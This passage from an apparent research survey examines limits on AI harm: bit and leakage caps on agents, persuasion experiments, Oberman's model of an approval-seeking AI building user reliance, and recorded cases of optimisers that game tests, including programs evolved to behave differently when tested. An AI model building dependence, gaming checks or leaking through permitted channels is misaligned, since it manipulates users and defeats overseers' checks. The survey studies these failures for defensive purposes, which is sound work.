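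With ten types on the list, each call has eleven possible outcomes and carries at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. Eight calls carry at most 28 bits and allow about 210 million sequences of outcomes, few enough for a program to check them all. The proof treats the language model as an adversary, so it doesn't rely on the model's training.

The weakness in Metere's count is that the 3.5 bits cover the type of each call but not its contents, such as the full text of a file the call writes. To bound the contents as well, engineers would have to restrict them to a list. For example, a call that can only open one of 1,000 approved pages carries about 10 bits. Metere acknowledges that the guarantee also doesn't cover ordinary messages to the user, and leaves those to a separate program that scans for sensitive data.

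The agent may also run scripts, and Metere checks each one by working out every effect it could have. If the analysis can't summarise some of the code, it treats the script as able to do anything. The result is sound but excludes nothing, like the energy total that includes a wooden bench.

*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, bounds how much protected data an agent can leak by how much it has read. For example, an agent that may read payroll records and fetch public web pages could reveal the records through its requests. In the proposed design, a ledger records how many bytes of each protected kind have reached the agent. However much the agent later sends, it can't leak more of that kind than it has read, because processing data can't add information about its source. If it has read 64 bytes of private data and sends two requests of 50 bytes each, it has leaked at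 most 64 bytes of that data.

This approach fits useful work better than a cap on output, because an agent can write hundreds of pages without leaking a secret it has never seen. But it doesn't protect a secret that the agent needs for its job. The vault code is 9 bytes when stored as text, so an agent that has read it can leak all of it. The ledger also depends on correct labels, and it covers only secrecy, so it wouldn't stop an agent from pressing the button that cuts off a million houses.

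### People who read the answers

A person who reads an AI system's answers can take any action a person can, so the harm depends on how strongly the answers influence that person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this influence in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

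The AI systems moved opinions about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Champion debaters moved them about 8 points more, though they had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coached debaters reached 9.7 points, 4.1 fewer than the AI in that experiment.

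The same experiment limited the AI's output in one group to match the debaters, so that it wrote about 55 words a message after a delay of about 92 seconds. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words in under a second. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 under the limit (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit removed the AI's advantage over experts, but the AI still changed people's opinions. Each conversation had between six and seven replies, so the limited AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and the unlimited one about 1,900. Cutting the text by more than 80 per cent still left about 70 per cent of the effect. By Shannon's estimate, 350 words of English, which is less than a page, hold roughly 2,000 bits. A cap that allows one useful page therefore also allows a conversation that moves opinions by almost 10 points on average.

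Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it delivers. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and this number closely predicted the persuasive effect across the groups. But the amount of information can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters seem to have made only four or five such claims per conversation and still persuaded people as well as the limited AI did. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered.

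The results are averages over people who volunteered for online studies, so they don't bound what a short message could do to one particular person. The researchers also set the message length by instructing the AI and did not block longer messages. In a separate experiment without any limit, the AI persuaded people to give an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

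The AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation probably matters less than repeated ones.

Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied. This matters for *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026), which proves a bound for a receiver who is much harder to fool. The receiver must guess a string of bits, and an AI that knows the string wants the receiver to guess 1 as often as possible, whether or not that is right. The receiver knows exactly how the AI chooses its messages and responds in the best possible way.

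Suppose 30 per cent of the pumps in a plant are faulty. Without advice, a technician leaves every pump in place and is right 70 per cent of the time. An AI whose goal is to get pumps replaced, using only one bit per pump, recommends replacing every faulty pump and three in seven of the sound ones. Half the pumps it recommends replacing are faulty, so the technician has no reason to refuse. The technician now replaces 60 per cent of the pumps instead of none, and is still right 70 per cent of the time.

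Yachbes and Tardos prove that the receiver can gain from such an adviser when the bits are related, but that its accuracy is at most 1.5 times what it would be without advice. In their six-bit example, it is about 1.26 times. This bound limits the good a misaligned adviser can do, but not the harm. The model assumes that the receiver knows the AI's rule and can ignore its message, so advice can't lower accuracy. The participants who couldn't recognise false claims had no such protection, and even in the model, accuracy doesn't include the cost of replacing sound pumps.

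Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies what happens when people come to rely on advice. Let ε be the share of a person's actions that follow the AI's advice instead of the person's own plan. After a message m,

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε(t) + η(m) (1 − ε(t)),

where η(m) measures how much the message builds reliance and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. The AI is rewarded by the user's approval, and a user who relies on it more also approves of it more. It can therefore sometimes gain by sending a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance.

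In Oberman's numerical example, such a message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units and raises reliance by 0.01. The extra reliance then adds approval in every later round, with each round counting 5 per cent less than the one before. The added approval totals about 0.097 over a 15-round session, less than the 0.1 lost, but 0.102 over 16 rounds, so building reliance then produces a net gain. If the relationship never ended and reliance didn't fade, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time.

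The AI in this example has only three possible messages, so a cap of two bits a round would change nothing. A check at launch doesn't help either. No single message can shift the person's behaviour by more than the current ε, so every message passes a test against that level, even as ε rises.

Oberman proves what two other limits achieve. The first, a cap on ε enforced from outside the conversation, bounds how much the AI can reduce what the person is able to secure. In the example the lost share equals ε, so a cap of 1 per cent limits the loss to 1 per cent of the total value at stake. Oberman's general bound is much looser. With the same discounting of later rounds, a cap of 1 per cent guarantees only that the loss is at most a fifth, and a cap of 5 per cent or more guarantees nothing. The second limit, similar to the requirement that the oracle's reward end with each answer, is to wipe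 the AI's memory and the person's reliance every 15 rounds. This removes the AI's incentive to build reliance, but it doesn't limit the influence within a session, which can be large if the person trusts the AI from the start. Neither limit reverses what has already happened, so someone who has sold a house on the AI's advice doesn't get it back when the memory is wiped.

The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out the possibility that people use advice to form a new plan of their own, change what they want, or lose skills through disuse. The cap on ε is also harder to enforce than a cap on bits, which engineers can count as they leave the machine. Someone would have to observe how often a person overrules the advice, and Oberman points out that any institution that set the cap would consist of people who use the advice themselves.

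## Recorded cases of optimisers using effects their model left out

The charged gripper is an invented example, but researchers have recorded real cases in which a search program produced a design or movement that relied on an effect missing from the researchers' model. The programs were simple and nobody was hurt. For each case, we can ask whether an energy or bit limit would have held and whether it would have prevented the unwanted result.

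### Logic cells with no connection to the output

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. Such an algorithm scores a population of candidate designs, then builds the next generation by copying and mixing mostly the best ones, with a few random changes. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, where software can set what each logic cell does and which neighbours it takes signals from. The experiment used 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits described each design.

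The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, and its cells responded in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated. None of the first 50 designs, which were random, could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best design's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

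To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that held cells at constant values, one after another, and released any cell if holding it constant lowered the score. Thirty-two cells had to stay free, including some with no connected path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely degraded the circuit, although no neighbour took its result as an input. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

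Digital designers ignore both effects. They treat a cell as a switch that affects only the cells wired to it, the kind of simplification that Rowhammer attacks exploit. The genetic algorithm never used that model, because it scored each design by its behaviour on the chip. Thompson welcomed the result because the circuit needed so few cells, but it depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range the population had experienced, but made occasional errors when he warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Its score fell by about 7 per cent in another region of the same chip.

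The chip would have stayed within an energy limit, but the limit would not have prevented the coupling. Switching a cell on a chip of that period probably took a few trillionths of a joule, and the coupling needs only a fraction of that, so any energy budget large enough for cells to switch is also large enough for them to disturb their neighbours.

The circuit would also have met a cap on output bits, since it gave only one bit per tone, so that cap would have been just as irrelevant. Engineers could instead have capped the algorithm's choice of design, for example at 10 bits, by making it pick from 1,024 designs they had already tested. That would have excluded the strange circuit, but probably also every useful one, unless the engineers already knew how to build a tone detector from 100 cells without a clock.

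### An oscillator that received a radio signal

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes a similar experiment, in which the algorithm was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave without an input signal. The algorithm could use ten transistors, connected by a board of programmable switches. The circuit had to oscillate at 25 kilohertz without the capacitors that normally set the timing.

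Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits did not oscillate stably and instead amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. The circuit board's copper tracks served as the aerial and were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of these circuits also reacted to a person's hand nearby, which confirmed the high resistance.

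Other circuits in the same series relied on the laboratory equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because it gave the current a path to earth. Some stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged, apparently because they depended on tiny disturbances in the mains supply.

The energy balance holds for the radio circuit if the power flowing in includes the radio waves. An engineer who left them out would hardly notice the error, because 10 millivolts across 100 million ohms is a trillionth of a watt. But that much power at room temperature can carry up to about 350 million bits a second, according to the formula that bounds any channel's capacity from its total power, so no practical energy limit would have kept the signal out.

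A cap on the bits a system sends doesn't limit the bits it receives. The counting bound on its output still holds, but a design can depend on signals from a neighbour's computer. Preventing that requires a limit on sensing, and engineers can't disconnect a sensor they don't know about. They could put the board in a metal box and run it from a battery, which would block most radio signals and mains disturbances even if their sources were unknown. A design could still depend on the oscilloscope, because the experimenters attached it to check the circuit.

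Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because programmers have to specify in advance which signals can affect a circuit. A verifier that checked the design in such a simulation would probably have rejected it, because the simulated circuit would have had no signal to amplify. Cases like the gripper are more dangerous, because the plan works in the model and the omitted effect does harm.

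Incoming information can also make engineers' tests unreliable. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which Charles Ofria bred small self-copying programs and tried to remove every mutation that made them copy faster. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. But the test always used the same inputs, and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied faster outside it. When Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that copied faster only some of the time, so some passed by chance. He solved the problem by comparing each program's speed with that of its ancestors during normal operation.

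The programs needed one bit of incoming information to tell the test from normal operation, and one more bit to act on it. A cap on bits would not have helped if it left the programs any choice.

### Limits on computing and on messages

Another experiment in the collection did include a resource limit. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution, had a cap on the processor time each candidate program could use, which was meant to stop programs from running forever. It produced programs that slept forever, and these stayed within the cap because sleeping uses no processor time.

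A bit cap would have worked in a five-in-a-row tournament that Lehman and colleagues also describe, in which programs played on an unlimited board. One program, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move to an extremely distant square. Its opponents enlarged their stored copies of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.

Suppose each opponent had 64 million bytes of memory and used one byte per square. Crashing an opponent would take a board of more than 64 million squares, and naming one square on a board that size takes about 26 bits. Naming a square on a 32-by-32 board, which is large enough for a good game, takes 10 bits. A cap between 10 and 26 bits per move would therefore have prevented the crash and allowed useful play, as long as the organisers fixed in advance which square each message meant. Otherwise, even a one-bit message could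 stand for a distant square.

An energy limit would not have helped the losing players or prevented the 2026 incidents in which AI agents accessed outside computer systems during tests, because the energy involved was negligible.

### Free energy in simulators

Some optimisers have exploited effects that exist in the model but not in reality. In the early 1990s Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, some that were bred to swim reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

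The cause was the Euler method, a simple way to calculate motion in short time steps. For each step, it assumes that speed and force stay at their starting values. For a weight that swings on a spring at a rate of ω radians per second, with time steps of length Δt, the method multiplies the energy E at every step:

E(next) = (1 + ω²Δt²) × E(now).

With time steps of a hundredth of a second, a simulated weight that swings once in about three seconds (ω = 2) gains 4 per cent in energy each second. A weight that swings about three times a second (ω = 20) gains 4 per cent at every step, so its energy is 50 times larger after one second. The error is small for slow movements, so the researchers had little reason to notice it until the algorithm favoured fast ones.

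Some simulated creatures bred for jumping knocked two corners of their bodies together, triggering an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. Nick Cheney and colleagues later bred soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The algorithm produced robots with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed the cells back out, and those pushes drove the robots across the floor.

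An energy budget on the creatures' simulated muscles would not have prevented any of the three cases. The creatures would have stayed within it, because their extra energy came from the simulator. Real copies of them would have failed to move, which is harmless, but a plan that passed a safety check because of an effect that doesn't exist would be dangerous.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller that brakes aircraft landing on a ship. The score penalised large forces on the aircraft, its hook, the cable and the pilot. The algorithm found controllers that produced forces too large for the computer to store, which the program recorded as zero. These controllers received perfect scores, although a real aircraft would have experienced the enormous force.

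### Conservation as a check on the world model

These cases suggest a second use for conservation laws. Besides limiting a real machine, engineers can use them to test the model that a planner searches. For each simulated plan, a checking program adds up the energy of everything in the model and compares the change with the energy that the motors and other listed sources supplied:

E(end) − E(start) ≤ energy supplied.

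If the left side is larger, the simulator has created energy, and the verifier rejects the plan. This check applies Willems's inequality for a dissipative system to a calculation instead of a machine. It would have caught the twitching swimmers, the jumpers and the vibrating robots without anyone needing to know about the three different errors.

The braking controllers would have passed, because the inequality allows energy losses, such as those from friction. Catching them requires a stricter check that also accounts for those losses. A 20-tonne aircraft landing at 60 metres per second carries 36 million joules, and stopping it within 100 metres takes an average force of 360,000 newtons. A simulation that stops the aircraft but records no force clearly hasn't accounted for that energy.

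Every numerical simulation has small errors, so the check also needs a tolerance. An optimiser will tend to use all of it. If engineers allow the energy to grow by 0.1% at each step, a plan of 1,000 steps can end with 2.7 times the energy it should have. The tolerance must therefore apply to the whole plan, just as a bit cap must apply to the whole job.

### Learned world models

A programmer can correct an error in a physics engine, but errors are harder to locate in a world model that a neural network has learned from data. Some researchers now use video generators as world models that predict what a camera would see after an action.

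Evaluators can check the physics of a generated video by measuring the objects in it. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems*, a 2025 benchmark, tracks a bouncing ball and calculates its energy from its height and speed. In footage of a real ball, this energy stays nearly constant between bounces and drops at each bounce. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses quantities that don't depend on the scale of the picture. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, whatever its speed. The best of the eight models tested scored 57.76 out of 100 over 40 such tasks, which cover many parts of physics besides conservation laws.

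Scores for conservation itself are lower. *T2VPhysBench* (2025) tested ten models that generate video from text, and their scores for conservation laws ran from 0.13 to 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PVBench*, generated about 7,200 videos with six newer and older models, starting either from text alone or from text and an image. These are the results for text alone, out of 100:

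| Model | Following the instructions | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 18.7 |
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 24.8 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 20.5 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 22.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 25.3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 30.0 |

The models differ greatly in how well they follow instructions but much less in how well they respect mechanics. Wan2.2 follows instructions better than its predecessor, Wan2.1, but scores lower on mechanics.

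Chen and colleagues convert each measurement into a mark from 1 to 5, using thresholds they set by hand, and the last column also covers whether objects balance and respond properly to forces. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model breaks a conservation law. A score of 30, for example, doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the videos create or destroy energy, but it does suggest that large departures from conservation are common. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) also reports departures from momentum and energy conservation in predicted vehicle collisions, where errors matter more for safety than they do with a bouncing ball.

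A verifier that rejected every plan whose predicted video broke a conservation law might reject nearly all plans, including useful ones. A tolerance wide enough to accept ordinary predictions would also accept some plans that work only because the model predicts energy that has no source. The verifier would also need real measurements. When Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model judge the same physical properties from the videos, it gave full marks 74 per cent of the time, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with human ratings, compared with 0.84 for scores calculated from measured quantities.

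Results for video generators may not carry over to smaller learned models that predict the joint angles of one machine. Engineers can also build conservation of energy into such a model, so that its predictions can't create energy whatever it has learned.

### What a conservation check misses

A plan can conserve energy and still exploit something its designers did not intend. Before Sims's creatures learned to walk, the algorithm produced tall, rigid ones that fell over, because falling gave them a high average speed. Their speed came from the gravitational energy a tall body holds, so a conservation check would have passed them. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

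The check also relies on the model's formula for energy. In another case that Lehman and colleagues report, physicists used a genetic algorithm to find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point, because the physicists' formula for the forces between atoms gave that impossible arrangement a very low energy. A simulation based on the formula could conserve energy perfectly while the atoms collapsed into one another.

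Energy conservation doesn't help with the charged gripper either, because a model can omit a variable and still conserve energy exactly. The laboratory model turns all the work of rubbing the gripper along the tray into heat, but in reality a few thousandths of a joule go into separating electric charge. This difference can't be found from the simulation alone. Someone would have to compare the model with measurements of the real arm, and the missing energy is less than a thousandth of the 9 joules needed to lift the vials.
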